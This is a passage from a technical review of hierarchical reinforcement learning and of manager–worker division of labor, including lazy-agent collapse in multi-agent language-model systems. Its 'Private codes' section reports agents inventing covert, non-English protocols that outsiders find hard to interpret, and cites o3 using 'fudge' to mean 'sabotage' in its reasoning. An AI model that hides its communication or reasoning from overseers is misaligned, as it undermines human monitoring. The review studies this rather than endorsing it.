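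These results depend on rewards chosen by people who knew the game. In the two smaller games, Henaff and colleagues trained one option on the task reward and replaced the other options' rewards with ones learned by DIAYN. The agents learned more slowly but reached similar final scores. Henaff and colleagues did not report this test for NetHack. Adding options with irrelevant rewards also slowed learning, although the manager eventually learned not to use them.

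Separate objectives have also worked on large collections of recorded behavior. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) trained agents on up to a billion recorded steps from four difficult simulated tasks. In its method, SHARSA, the manager learns to propose states that the recorded agent reached some steps later, then picks the proposal with the highest estimated value. The worker learns to imitate the recorded actions that led to a given later state. Because the recordings never change, an improving worker can't make the manager's data out of date.

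Flat methods often stopped improving as the data grew. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, though they fully mastered none of them. Part of the gain may have little to do with a division of labor, since a flat policy also improved greatly on many of the tasks when its value estimates were computed over several steps at a time.

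## Can limiting what each level knows force a division?

Separate rewards give each level its own job but usually let both levels see everything. A worker that knows the whole task can do it without its manager, and a manager can make every decision for its worker if it can send enough detail. Limits on information address both problems directly and return to Dayan and Hinton's second rule, information hiding.

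### How much a manager can send

Picking one of n equally likely options sends log₂ n bits, so a manager that picks one of eight options every ten steps sends at most 3 bits per choice. Dictating one of four moves at every step would take 2 bits per step, or 20 bits over those ten steps. The worker therefore has to work out most of the moves from what it sees.

If the manager picks an option at every step, it can send 3 bits per step, which is more than enough to specify each move, since four of the eight options can stand for up, down, left and right. Constant switching therefore lets the manager choose every move itself. When training pushes the termination probability β toward 1, the manager's capacity grows tenfold in this example, even though the number of options stays the same.

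A goal made of continuous numbers, as in FuN or HIRO, has no such ceiling unless noise limits its precision. Written instructions have a very high ceiling. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 200-token instruction could carry about 3,300. Ordinary English uses only part of that capacity, but a ten-digit answer needs only 33 bits. An orchestrator that has already solved a problem can write the answer into the instruction, and the subagent can copy it back, even if the two work in separate contexts.

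A tight limit on each worker's information can also make several workers better than one, which the final reward alone does not do. Suppose each of the four moves is best in a quarter of a maze's cells, and a worker can use only 1 bit of information about its position per step. A single worker would need 2 bits to choose correctly everywhere, so it makes mistakes. Two workers can avoid these mistakes if one takes the cells where the best move is up or right and the other takes the rest. Each worker uses 1 bit, and the manager's choice between them supplies the second. If each worker's cells form one large area, the manager has to choose only when the robot crosses from one area to the other.

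Gottwald and Braun (2018) generalize this result in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*. Their analysis suggests that when every unit can process only so much information, the best arrangement is specialized units with coordinators above them. *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems* (2019) turns the theory into a training method, with limits on both the choice of expert and the experts themselves. The argument applies only when the limit restricts what a unit can do. A network large enough to learn the whole maze has no such limit, so the designer has to add one.

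### Putting a price on information

Capacity is the most a manager could send. Mutual information measures how much actually gets through. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, apply it to an agent that receives a new goal at the start of each episode. The information about goal G in action A, given state S, is

I(A; G | S) = E[log₂ (π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s))],

where π₀ is the agent's average behavior over all goals. Averaging this log ratio over actions gives a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are equal.

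Suppose the goal in a T-shaped maze is equally likely to be at the left or right end. In the stem, the robot walks forward whichever goal it has, so the ratio is 1 and the information is zero. At the junction, a robot that always turns toward its goal has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, which is 1 bit of information.

The bottleneck penalty subtracts a price λ for each bit from the reward:

J = E[reward] − λ I(A; G | S)

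If a correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the best policy turns correctly with probability 1/(1 + 2^(−1/λ)). The price has these effects:

| Price per bit, λ | Correct turns | Bits used at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.02 |

At a low price, the robot uses the goal where it matters and nowhere else. At a high price, it almost ignores the goal.

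Calculating π₀ exactly requires averaging over every possible goal, which is often impractical. Goyal and colleagues avoid this by splitting the policy into an encoder, which maps the state and the goal to a noisy code z, and a decoder, which maps the state and the code to an action. The action cannot contain more information about the goal than the code does, so limiting that information in the code also limits it in the action.

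The code's own average distribution, p(z | s), is just as hard to calculate. The training therefore compares each code with a fixed distribution q, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

E[KL(p(z | s, g) ‖ q(z))] = I(Z; G | S) + E[KL(p(z | s) ‖ q(z))]

The last term can't be negative, so the charge on the left is always at least as large as the information. This is called a variational bound. If the code is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, the KL term is

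½(m² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. It is a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, so ordinary gradient training can reduce it.

The bound can overestimate how much information the code carries. If the code has mean +1 for the right-hand goal and −1 for the left, with σ = 1, the bound is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, while the code carries about 0.49 bits. If the mean is 0 for both goals, the bound and the information are both zero.

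### InfoBot

InfoBot's encoder resembles a manager because it alone sees the goal, and the decoder resembles a worker. They train together on one reward. The penalty for sending information makes the encoder send less in the current state and leads the agent toward later states where it will need less information about the goal.

In the main tests, the agent trained in small mazes and then faced larger ones without further training. It saw only nearby cells and earned a reward only at the goal. After training in two-room mazes, it solved mazes of ten small rooms almost every time, while A2C, a standard flat algorithm, solved fewer than half. In another task, the agent started in the middle of a three-by-three grid of rooms and had to find an object in one of the outer rooms. During training, each room measured 3 by 3 cells.

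| Agent | Success, rooms of 5 by 5 | Success, rooms of 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot's network, no charge | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The middle row shows that splitting the network into an encoder and a decoder did not help by itself, so the gain came from the penalty. The agent trained with the penalty learned habits that suit any goal, such as following walls in one task and walking from doorway to doorway in the other.

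The charge is also high where the goal matters, in places that Goyal and colleagues call decision states. In the T-shaped maze, only the junction is a decision state. Methods that look for well-traveled cells would also mark the whole stem, since every cell in it lies on the way to both goals. To test whether decision states are useful, the team froze the encoder and gave a new agent in a new maze a bonus for visiting places with a high charge. The bonus shrank with repeated visits. With three rooms, this agent succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for two standard exploration methods. With five rooms, it succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for an agent given a curiosity bonus and 0 percent for one given a bonus based on visit counts.

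InfoBot's encoder thus intervenes where a designer might want a manager to, without a termination function or a fixed schedule. But it can still send detailed codes at every step if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty.

### Subpolicies that compete without a manager

In *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019), Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues remove the manager. They argue that a manager has to handle every state the system can reach, so it can become the weak point when the system moves to a new environment.

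Each subpolicy, or primitive, has its own encoder and pays for information about the state. Its information cost L is the same KL term as before. The subpolicy that uses the most information tends to take control, with shares

αₖ = exp(Lₖ) / Σ exp(Lⱼ),

and each subpolicy earns its share α of the reward minus λL. Suppose two subpolicies use 2 nats and 1 nat in some state. Their shares are 73 and 27 percent. If the first raises its use to 3 nats, its share grows to 88 percent. When the reward is 1, this is worth doing only if a nat costs less than 0.15. In a state where a subpolicy can't earn a reward, information is pure cost, so each subpolicy should learn to pay attention only where it is competent.

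The price alone does not guarantee this. Goyal and colleagues note that several subpolicies could still specialize in the same states, which is why they add the competition. One subpolicy could also win everywhere. To prevent that, they subtract a further penalty, Σ αₖLₖ, which they show is equal to

−H(α) + log Σ exp(Lⱼ).

Reducing this term raises the entropy H of the shares and lowers the largest information cost. The even use of subpolicies therefore comes partly from the objective itself, as with load balancing in mixture-of-experts models.

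For the hardest test, the team first trained an ant robot to walk in the open. They then made four copies of the walking policy and moved them to a maze where the robot had to reach a randomly chosen goal. The table gives success rates.

| Method | 3 goals | 10 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Flat policy (PPO) | 11% | 4% |
| Option-critic | 18% | 7% |
| Learned manager over the same kind of subpolicies | 21% | 11% |
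| MLSH, which trains manager and subpolicies in phases | 32% | 5% |
| Competing subpolicies | 68% | 40% |

The large gap between the third and last rows suggests that the manager was an obstacle. But the two systems also choose subpolicies differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the information penalty. In a simpler task with two subpolicies, both stayed in use throughout training, and the system outperformed a flat agent. When a simulated figure learned to imitate walks, jumps and flips, four subpolicies took control in visibly different groups of states.

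This design keeps the workers separate by removing the manager level, so it also leaves no order or plan for a person to read.

### Withholding the task from one level

A designer can also withhold an input instead of penalizing its use. *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers* (2016) did this for simulated walking bodies. Its low-level controller received only readings from the body. A high-level controller received all the information needed for the task, but could influence movement only by sending a signal through a narrow channel.

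Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, withhold information from a default policy, which learns alongside the agent but never controls it. The agent loses reward for behaving differently from the default:

J = E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λ KL(π(a | everything) ‖ π₀(a | partial view)))]

The default policy learns to predict the agent's actions. Because it doesn't see the goal, it can at best learn the average behavior over all goals, such as a steady walk. Galashov and colleagues show that this KL term is never smaller than the information about the hidden inputs in the agent's actions, so the method penalizes the same thing as InfoBot. If the default policy sees everything the agent sees, it can copy the agent, and the KL term then falls to zero and no longer encourages shared habits.

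In a task where a four-legged robot walked from target to target, the KL term was low between targets and jumped near each one, where the robot had to stop and turn. The learned default sped up training considerably when rewards were rare and the body was complex. It had little or no effect when rewards were frequent or the body was simple, probably because frequent rewards already gave the agent enough guidance and a simple body gave it few habits to share.

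*Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a manager and worker. Only the manager receives information about the task. The worker observes its own body and, in some tasks, the positions of the boxes, and it receives a signal from the manager at every step. Without the task information, the worker can't do the job alone, because it can't tell which box belongs on which target. The manager could still dictate every move, so the system penalizes it when its signal departs from a default.

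The choice of default can also discourage abrupt changes. In one version, the default for each signal is a fixed fraction of the previous one, plus noise. If the fraction is 0.95 and the manager's signal is equally noisy, the penalty is about 0.01 nats for keeping the signal at 1 and about 19.5 for flipping it to −1. With a default that doesn't depend on the previous signal, the penalty is 0.5 in both cases. The penalty in this version works like a deliberation cost that depends on how much the signal changes.

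The hierarchy learned at least as fast as Galashov and colleagues' flat design, with the largest advantage on harder tasks. Tirumala and colleagues then kept a worker that had learned to move one box to one target, and trained a new manager for a task with three possible targets. This was faster than starting from scratch. But when the new task required the robot to jump over a gap, training had to change the worker too, because it had never learned to jump and no signal from the manager could make it do so. They also tried the reverse, giving the manager no information about the robot's body. They could then move the manager from the ant to a different four-legged robot and train only a new worker.

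### Choosing what to withhold

The designer still has to decide which inputs each level gets. Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that either too many or too few inputs can hurt. Their first theorem shows that adding an input never reduces the KL divergence between the distributions of inputs a network receives on an old task and on a new one, so a skill that depends on more inputs is more likely to meet unfamiliar conditions. Their second theorem shows that a network with more inputs can imitate the original behavior more closely on average.

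For example, a skill that receives only the current view of a maze can learn to follow corridors but not to avoid one it has already searched. If it receives its whole history, it can learn both, but it may also learn the order of corridors in the task it was trained on, which is useless in the next task.

Salter and colleagues' method, APES, starts with the whole history and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each input, with a penalty for spreading attention over many inputs. It transferred skills better than methods with hand-picked inputs in a corridor maze and a block-stacking task. A limit is good here if the skills work on the next task, so the designer has to know something about that task.

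### The same bottleneck with a frozen and a learning worker

All these methods combine the bottleneck with something else, so their success doesn't show that the bottleneck alone is enough. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, separate the bottleneck's effect from that of other additions more clearly. They first trained a network, which became the worker, to predict the moves of expert agents that visited colored locations in a certain order, in a grid world and with the ant.

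A manager network then learned to steer the worker by changing the worker's internal activations. At each step, a gate set how much a new signal replaced the old one. Training rewarded accurate prediction of the experts' moves and penalized the manager's signal. During this stage, the manager received the whole recorded trip, including later steps, but no labels for the locations.

The team tested a wide range of penalties with the same bottleneck, once with the worker frozen and once with both networks training together. With a frozen worker, a broad range of penalties produced the intended division of labor, with the manager changing its signal almost exactly when the expert set off for a new location. Joint training did not produce this division. At most penalties, the manager sent one signal at the start and never changed it.

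Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to what the worker had learned before the freeze. It had a separate internal representation of going to each location, so the manager could control it efficiently by naming one location at a time. A worker that is still learning can probably adapt to a single signal, in which case the manager gains nothing by sending others.

The team next trained the manager on longer sequences in new orders, rewarding it only for completing the whole sequence. The system with the frozen worker learned to succeed often, while the jointly trained one stayed near zero. GRPO also stayed near zero when it trained the pretrained network's moves directly, because that network initially completed a sequence only about once in a million attempts. A manager that had to send a new signal at every step began with a fairly high success rate but failed to improve, which suggests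 that committing to a signal for many steps helped mainly with credit assignment. The tasks consist of reusable pieces by design, so they favor a hierarchy that finds those pieces.

### Too tight, too loose, or just unused

The right penalty on communication can lie in a narrow range. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) measured this for agents trained by reward to choose both what to send and how precisely to send it. Solving the task perfectly required an average of at least 1.81 bits. With a low penalty, the agents used about 110 bits more than that, an excess of around sixty times the minimum. A manager with so much spare capacity could dictate far more than a goal. With a penalty of 0.008 or higher, communication fell below 1.81 bits and performance dropped. Some of the excess was useful, since it made the system more robust.

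A tight limit on information can also slow learning, even when the agents could eventually cope with it. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model designs the message format for a team of game-playing agents. Smaller messages mostly preserved performance, but heavy compression slowed training in a harder scenario where the agents had more trouble inferring the state.

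Giving agents enough capacity to communicate doesn't guarantee that they will learn to use it. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) compared two senders with the same two-bit limit. The team completed the task when the sender used a code designed by engineers, but fell well short when the sender learned its code by reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that early messages are close to random, so the receiver learns to act without them, and the sender then gets little training signal. The same paper found that messages help less when agents already affect each other physically. Limiting messages does not limit what a worker knows if it can feel where its partner is pushing.

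### Compressed messages between language models

Limiting the length of a language model's message is a poor way to limit the information in it. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He and Narayan, 2025) studied systems in which one model summarizes a long text and another answers questions from the summary. The estimated mutual information between text and summary strongly predicted the quality of the answers. A summarizer with 7 billion parameters wrote summaries 4.6 times as concise as those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, and conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token. A 200-token cap that restricts a weak orchestrator to a general outline might therefore leave a stronger one room for the whole solution.

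Models can also learn to send less. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) trained agents for negotiation and similar exchanges. It measured the length of the whole conversation rather than of each reply, because a short message that leaves a question open can lead to several more. On one benchmark, the trained agents reached more goals with fewer tokens and messages. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) replaced words with internal activations. After training to compress them, a reasoning model could send between 8 and 128 steps of activations, about 1.8 to 28.8 percent of the full length. The receiving agent's success stayed higher and steadier than when the researchers cut messages short. Each step is a long list of numbers, so even eight steps can carry a very large amount of information, and a person can't read them.

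These experiments measure how little agents can send without failing, not which agent makes the decisions. Finding out who decides requires tracing what happens to a message. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes whether a message format can hold the necessary information, whether the sender picks the relevant evidence, and whether the receiver uses it correctly. A bottleneck controls only the first of these. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a way to locate the loss by separating useful content that the sender leaves out of the message from useful content that the receiver fails to use. Replaying the same message to different receivers removes any differences due to the sender. An engineer could use this test to check whether a subagent is ignoring its orchestrator.

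### Private codes

Mutual information depends only on probabilities. If a manager and worker swap the words "north" and "south" in every message, the worker makes the same moves and receives the same reward and information penalty, so the objective gives no advantage to the version a person would understand. A penalty on message length can even favor a different code, because an efficient code gives the shortest messages to the most frequent instructions, regardless of how they are worded in English.

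*GlossoGen* (2026) observed such codes among language-model agents that held different pieces of information in a simulated emergency and had a limited message budget. When the agents also had a stage for reviewing what had gone wrong, sufficiently capable models developed new, non-English languages with productive grammatical rules. New agents could learn these languages, including some models too weak to invent one. The paper attributes the languages to the budget, the review stage and the models' abilities, so a private code may not require joint training. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models may invent words and symbols under tight limits, and that similar models can develop covert protocols that outsiders find hard to interpret.

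Designers can penalize unreadable language, but *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that suppressing drift toward such language lowers the expected reward. It cites earlier training results in which a language penalty made a model's reasoning more readable but worsened its performance. In the extreme case, the penalty rules out the best code because that code is not English.

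Training with people in mind may reduce the conflict. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), models practiced repeated picture-identification games in simulation, with a penalty for long messages. They then communicated with people more efficiently as each interaction went on. A code that a human partner can't follow fails in such a game, so messages must be understandable as well as short. A manager and worker that talk only to each other can succeed with a code that people can't follow.

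*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) directly tests whether agents use terms the same way. Even familiar words may not have their usual meanings. The paper cites a report that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning. The protocol shows the agents the same events, checks how each one applies a term, and certifies only terms on which they rarely disagree. The agents then reason using only certified terms, and repeated tests can detect later changes in usage. This cut disagreement by 72 to 96 percent in simulations and by 51 percent between fine-tuned language models. Because the protocol compares agents only with each other, a term could pass even if a person would understand it differently.

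## Does a preserved division of labor improve performance?

Separate rewards, limits on information and frozen workers all add design work or training time. For a designer who only wants a high score, they are worthwhile only if a system that keeps its division of labor outperforms a good flat agent. HIRO solved ant tasks on which a flat agent made almost no progress. A year later, several of its designers co-wrote *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019), which traced most of HIRO's advantage to exploration and showed that flat agents could get much the same advantage without a manager.

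### Four possible benefits of a manager

Unlike joint movements, a manager's decisions last for several steps and refer to something meaningful, such as a position in the maze. Either property could make it easier to learn from experience or to collect useful experience, which gives four possible explanations. Nachum and colleagues tested these on four tasks. The ant had to walk through a U-shaped corridor (AntMaze), push a large block aside to reach a target (AntPush), or push a small block to a target without a maze (AntBlock) or with one (AntBlockMaze).

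| Possible benefit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning over longer steps | Change how many steps each of the manager's training examples covers | More than one step helped, mainly on AntMaze and AntPush, but longer was not clearly better |
| Learning with meaningful actions | Train a flat agent partly on HIRO's experience | The flat agent did about as well, with a slight drop on AntMaze |
| Exploring over longer steps | Change how long the manager keeps a goal while collecting experience | Longer tended to help on every task except AntMaze |
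| Exploring with meaningful actions | Have a flat system pursue random goals some of the time | It matched the hierarchical agents on every task except AntBlockMaze |

The flat agent in the second row trained alongside HIRO, taking 30 percent of its data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. It also used multi-step rewards, meaning its value estimates added the actual rewards from three steps to a prediction of the rest. A flat agent that used multi-step rewards but collected all its own data made almost no progress, so it failed for lack of good experience.

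The team then produced such experience without a manager. In a method called Explore & Exploit, one flat policy trains on the task reward and another learns to reach positions. Every few steps, the program picks one of them at random, with a 20 percent chance of choosing the goal-reaching policy. That policy's goal drifts randomly. In Switching Ensemble, five flat policies all train on the task reward, and the program switches among them at random. Switching Ensemble matched the hierarchical agents on every task except AntPush, where Explore & Exploit matched them. Both methods usually worked better when a policy stayed in control for several steps.

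These experiments removed the manager but kept some specialization. Explore & Exploit still has one policy for reaching places and another for earning reward, and merging them into one network with two outputs made its performance clearly worse. The experiments covered only managers that choose at fixed intervals and did not test transfer to new tasks.

### When collapse is the right response

If a hierarchy helps mainly with exploration, most of its value comes early. Once the robot knows the best route, committing to a subpolicy for many steps cannot shorten the route and may keep the robot from reacting in time. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, use a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric that makes this tradeoff exact. For a fixed set of options, the total regret after T steps is

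Regret = R(options) + T (V* − V*(options))

R(options) is the reward lost while the manager learns which options to use. V* is the best possible reward per step, and V*(options) is the best possible with those options. Options usually reduce the first term because the manager has fewer decisions to learn. The second term grows for as long as the system runs.

Suppose options earn an agent 500 extra units of reward during learning but lower the best achievable reward by 0.01 per step. The loss cancels this gain after 50,000 steps, and from then on a flat agent is ahead. A system that stopped committing to its options once it had learned the task would keep the gain and avoid most of the loss. Losing its division of labor would then be the best response to the task.

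If the options can already express the best policy, or keep learning until they can, the second term is zero, and collapse doesn't change the best achievable score. Liu and Jing's maze is close to this case. One option with enough exploration did better there than eight, which had mainly helped by compensating for poor exploration.

The timing of the collapse matters, however, because a system that collapses before it has explored loses the benefit that justified the hierarchy. In Liu and Jing's bandit example, the better option was never tried again. The argument also covers only the score on one task, not reusable skills or readable decisions.

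Hierarchies must have benefits beyond exploration, because they also help agents that learn from fixed recordings and never explore. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) reports that HIQL, one such hierarchical method, succeeded about 90 percent of the time in a large ant maze, compared with 16 percent for a flat method that learned its values in the same way.

They found two reasons for the gap. With a distant goal, the values of different actions are nearly equal, so small estimation errors hide which action is best. Recorded actions are also better examples for nearby goals, because a robot's next step is usually a sensible way to get where it went shortly afterward, but much less often a good way to reach the far end of the maze. Correcting only the first problem raised a flat agent to 55 percent.

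Zhou and Kao's method, SAW, corrects both. It first trains a helper policy to reach nearby goals, then trains a single flat policy to reach distant goals by imitating what the helper would do to reach places along the way. It gives more weight to places that bring the robot closer to the goal. SAW matched HIQL on the large ant maze. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, it succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for HIQL. It matched or beat HIQL on most of the 20 sets of recordings and was never more than a few points behind.

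SAW amounts to a deliberate collapse. It uses two levels to train the policy, and the finished agent needs only one.

### Gains in very long games

The main evidence that keeping both levels helps is that Scalable Option Learning (SOL) outperformed flat agents in NetHack. Henaff and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other characters and found the same pattern. SOL's network was only 3 percent larger than the flat one, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain its lead.

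Results on smaller tasks show where the hierarchy helped. In one, the player fights a crowd of zombies and has to retreat to a temple to heal, which restores about one health point every ten steps and brings no immediate reward. The other agents stalled after about five kills, while SOL kept improving. In a G-shaped maze where the robot has to move away from the goal before it can approach it, SOL succeeded about 70 percent of the time and the others never did. By contrast, flat agents largely solved the three standard versions of this kind of maze given enough training.

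SOL's division of labor came partly from rewards that engineers wrote for its subpolicies. In the G-shaped maze, these included rewards for speed in each of four directions. Without such rewards, the hierarchy lost its lead in NetHack. The results therefore support a division of labor that the designer maintains, but they give no reason to expect one to develop from the final reward alone.

A flat agent can receive the same extra rewards, but only in a fixed mixture. In the G-shaped maze, rewards for moving left and right conflict if they apply at the same time, but a manager can apply them at different times.

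Matthews and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SOL, developed this idea into a method called HBS. Its manager sets a weight for each of five rewards, and a single subpolicy learns to follow any combination of weights. The task rewarded agents for revealing new parts of the dungeon. HBS learned more slowly than the alternatives at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished ahead of both SOL and flat agents after 40 billion. It was the only agent that often reached landmarks in both of the dungeon's early branches. The flat agent trained only on the task reward probably always went down and never returned for a branch entrance it had missed.

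Matthews and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy improved exploration rather than long-term reasoning, which agrees with the ant experiments. If the manager's advantage came from thinking further ahead, its discount factor should matter a great deal, but changing it had little effect. A flat agent's returns, by contrast, rose as its discount factor increased to 0.9995 and collapsed above that. HBS with a manager discount factor close to 0.99 still outperformed the flat agent at 0.9995.

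This does not make the manager unnecessary in NetHack. HBS still had the highest return after 40 billion steps, so any early benefit had not worn off. The shadow-agent test from the ant tasks could show how the manager helps. If a flat agent trained partly on HBS's experience matched HBS's return, the manager would be useful only for collecting data. Otherwise, changing priorities during the game would be valuable in itself.

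### Long horizons, planning and reuse

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* separates two difficulties of long tasks, one of which is estimating values. In its combination-lock test, an agent passes through a row of states, each with one correct action, and any wrong action sends it back to the start. As the row grew to as many as 4,096 states, an agent that learned from one step at a time got worse much faster than one that used 64-step returns. The one-step agent's individual predictions looked about as accurate, but small errors accumulated along the row. A larger network helped little. Neither agent had a manager, so reducing this difficulty doesn't require one.

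The other difficulty is representing the policy, because the right movement can depend on a distant goal in a very complicated way. In a task where a robot arm rearranges eight cubes, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* found it hard to get any success without a two-level policy. It tried flat methods with a billion recorded steps, networks up to 35 times as large, and nine sets of tests on other design choices. This is stronger evidence for a hierarchical policy than a win over one standard flat agent. But the comparison did not include SAW, which might have trained a flat policy to do this task.

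Another argument concerns planning. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the outcomes of whole skills needs fewer predictions to cover a long trip, so errors have less chance to build up. If each prediction is right 98 percent of the time, a plan of sixty single moves is right throughout about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for a plan of three skills. This assumes that the robot can predict a skill's outcome as accurately as a single move's.

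Robots have performed better with a separate planner, which fits this argument. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared a model that turns images and instructions directly into movements with systems that add a vision-language planner above it. Over five trials, the model alone placed 3 of 15 fruits correctly, a simple hierarchy placed 9, and a carefully designed one placed 12. The best design included memory across episodes and ended each subtask once it had succeeded. The test is small, and it measures the value of a hierarchy that engineers assembled and that may not survive joint training.

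Reusing skills can justify a hierarchy even if learning them slows down the first task. If discovering skills takes 300,000 extra steps and saves 100,000 on each later task, the hierarchy breaks even after three. Klissarov and colleagues treat this tradeoff as a central question for the field, since a poorly matched set of skills may never save as many steps as it took to discover. Henaff and colleagues note that option-critic mainly helped with transfer and did not clearly improve performance on the original task. Examples of transfer include option-critic's faster recovery after the goal moved and the new manager that learned new tasks with frozen workers.

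### Why the comparisons disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the flat baselines. Henaff and colleagues tuned the weight of the extra rewards for flat agents but list a single discount factor, 0.99, for every agent. At 0.99, a reward 512 steps away counts for about 0.6 percent of its value, compared with 77 percent at 0.9995. In their published code, the manager's discount applies once per decision, so for a manager that chooses four 128-step options in a row, the same reward still counts for about 96 percent of its value. Some of SOL's lead may come from this longer view, which a flat agent could get from a higher discount factor. HBS's lead is harder to explain this way, because the discount factor was varied for both kinds of agent. Single-agent baselines raise the same problem for teams of language models.

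*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (ICLR Blogposts) notes that an agent can keep raising its NetHack score by killing weak monsters on the first levels, without getting closer to winning. At the lowest experience level, SOL's manager chose the health option 96 percent of the time, which kept the player on those levels. SOL later explored further, as a careful human player would, but its score is still a poor measure of progress. The same post reports that showing a flat agent its menus and inventory modestly improved its exploration, so a weak baseline may simply lack information.

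Partial observation may not explain SOL's advantage. NetHack hides most of the dungeon, and a running option could serve as memory, but both the flat and the hierarchical agents already had memory in their networks. SOL also performed best in the G-shaped maze, where the robot could observe everything relevant.

Dividing the labor helps more clearly when rewards are rare or misleading. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal and Hfaiedh, 2026) reports that a two-level agent outperformed its flat counterpart on long searches with few rewards. That comparison alone can't show whether the flat agent would have done as well with better exploration. In the G-shaped maze, the reward was frequent but at first favored moving in the wrong direction. A manager helped there because it could keep a subpolicy going while the task reward got worse.

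Task length alone does not determine the result either. Multi-step returns helped flat agents with long tasks, and SAW succeeded in humanoid mazes that take up to 3,000 steps. The ant experiments leave the effect of reuse most open. A flat agent that matches a hierarchy on one task may still have to relearn how to walk for the next, while a new manager can start with a worker that can already walk.

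## Do jointly trained language-model planners and workers collapse in the same way?

Teams of language models have no termination function β, so they have no direct counterpart to the drift that shortened options in option-critic. The indifference argument still applies, because a reward for the final answer is the same whichever model worked it out. The usual result is a lazy agent, which sends blank or copied replies while its partner solves the problem.

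Sunehag and colleagues described lazy agents in cooperative games in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2018). One agent learns something useful first. The other agent's clumsy early attempts then get in the way and lower the team's reward, so it learns to do nothing. Suppose one robot delivers eight parcels an hour alone, and an untrained second robot blocks the corridor and cuts the total to six. The team delivers more when the second robot stands still, even if two trained robots could deliver fourteen. Sunehag and colleagues gave each agent its own value estimate and trained the estimates to add up to the team's value, so that each agent's training signal reflects its own contribution better than the shared reward does.

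### How ReMA's reasoner lost its influence

ReMA, a system by Wan and colleagues for solving mathematics problems, has a planner and a reasoner that take turns. The planner breaks down the problem and comments on progress, and the reasoner does the calculations. They share one language model's weights and differ only in their instructions. Training uses a form of GRPO that gives every turn, even a blank reply, the advantage computed for the final answer.

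Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that ReMA's reasoner became lazy. This surprised them, because a useless reply gives the next agent less to build on, which should discourage laziness. One task was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner sent a blank reply, the planner marked the problem as finished, and the reasoner repeated 2,520. The right answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, and a reasoner that counted the letters itself could have caught the mistake.

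Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence with attention suppression. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier text. They blocked attention to every token of one message, in every layer, and compared the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. They used the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions as the measure of the message's influence.

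Suppose that after reading a message, the model gives the answer 1,260 a probability of 90 percent and 2,520 a probability of 10 percent. If blocking the message changes both to 50 percent, the message's influence is 0.37 nats. If blocking it changes them only to 88 and 12 percent, its influence is 0.002 nats. A message that copies an earlier answer tends to score low because the model can still see the original when the copy is blocked. But influence does not measure quality, since a confident mistake can change the next message as much as a correct step.

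Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell steadily toward zero, while the planner's grew. The pair solved 75.0 percent of the 500 problems in MATH500 before training and 74.4 percent after. Instructions never to send trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence and raised the score to 75.6 percent. The drop was three problems and the rise was six, so the influence measurements are better evidence of collapse than the scores.

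Zhang and colleagues also compared ReMA with a single model trained by GRPO and with Dr. MAMR, their repaired version of ReMA. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner and reasoner | 30.63 | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| ReMA | 42.62 | 51.97 | 57.24 |
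| One model trained alone | 45.70 | 55.08 | 58.05 |
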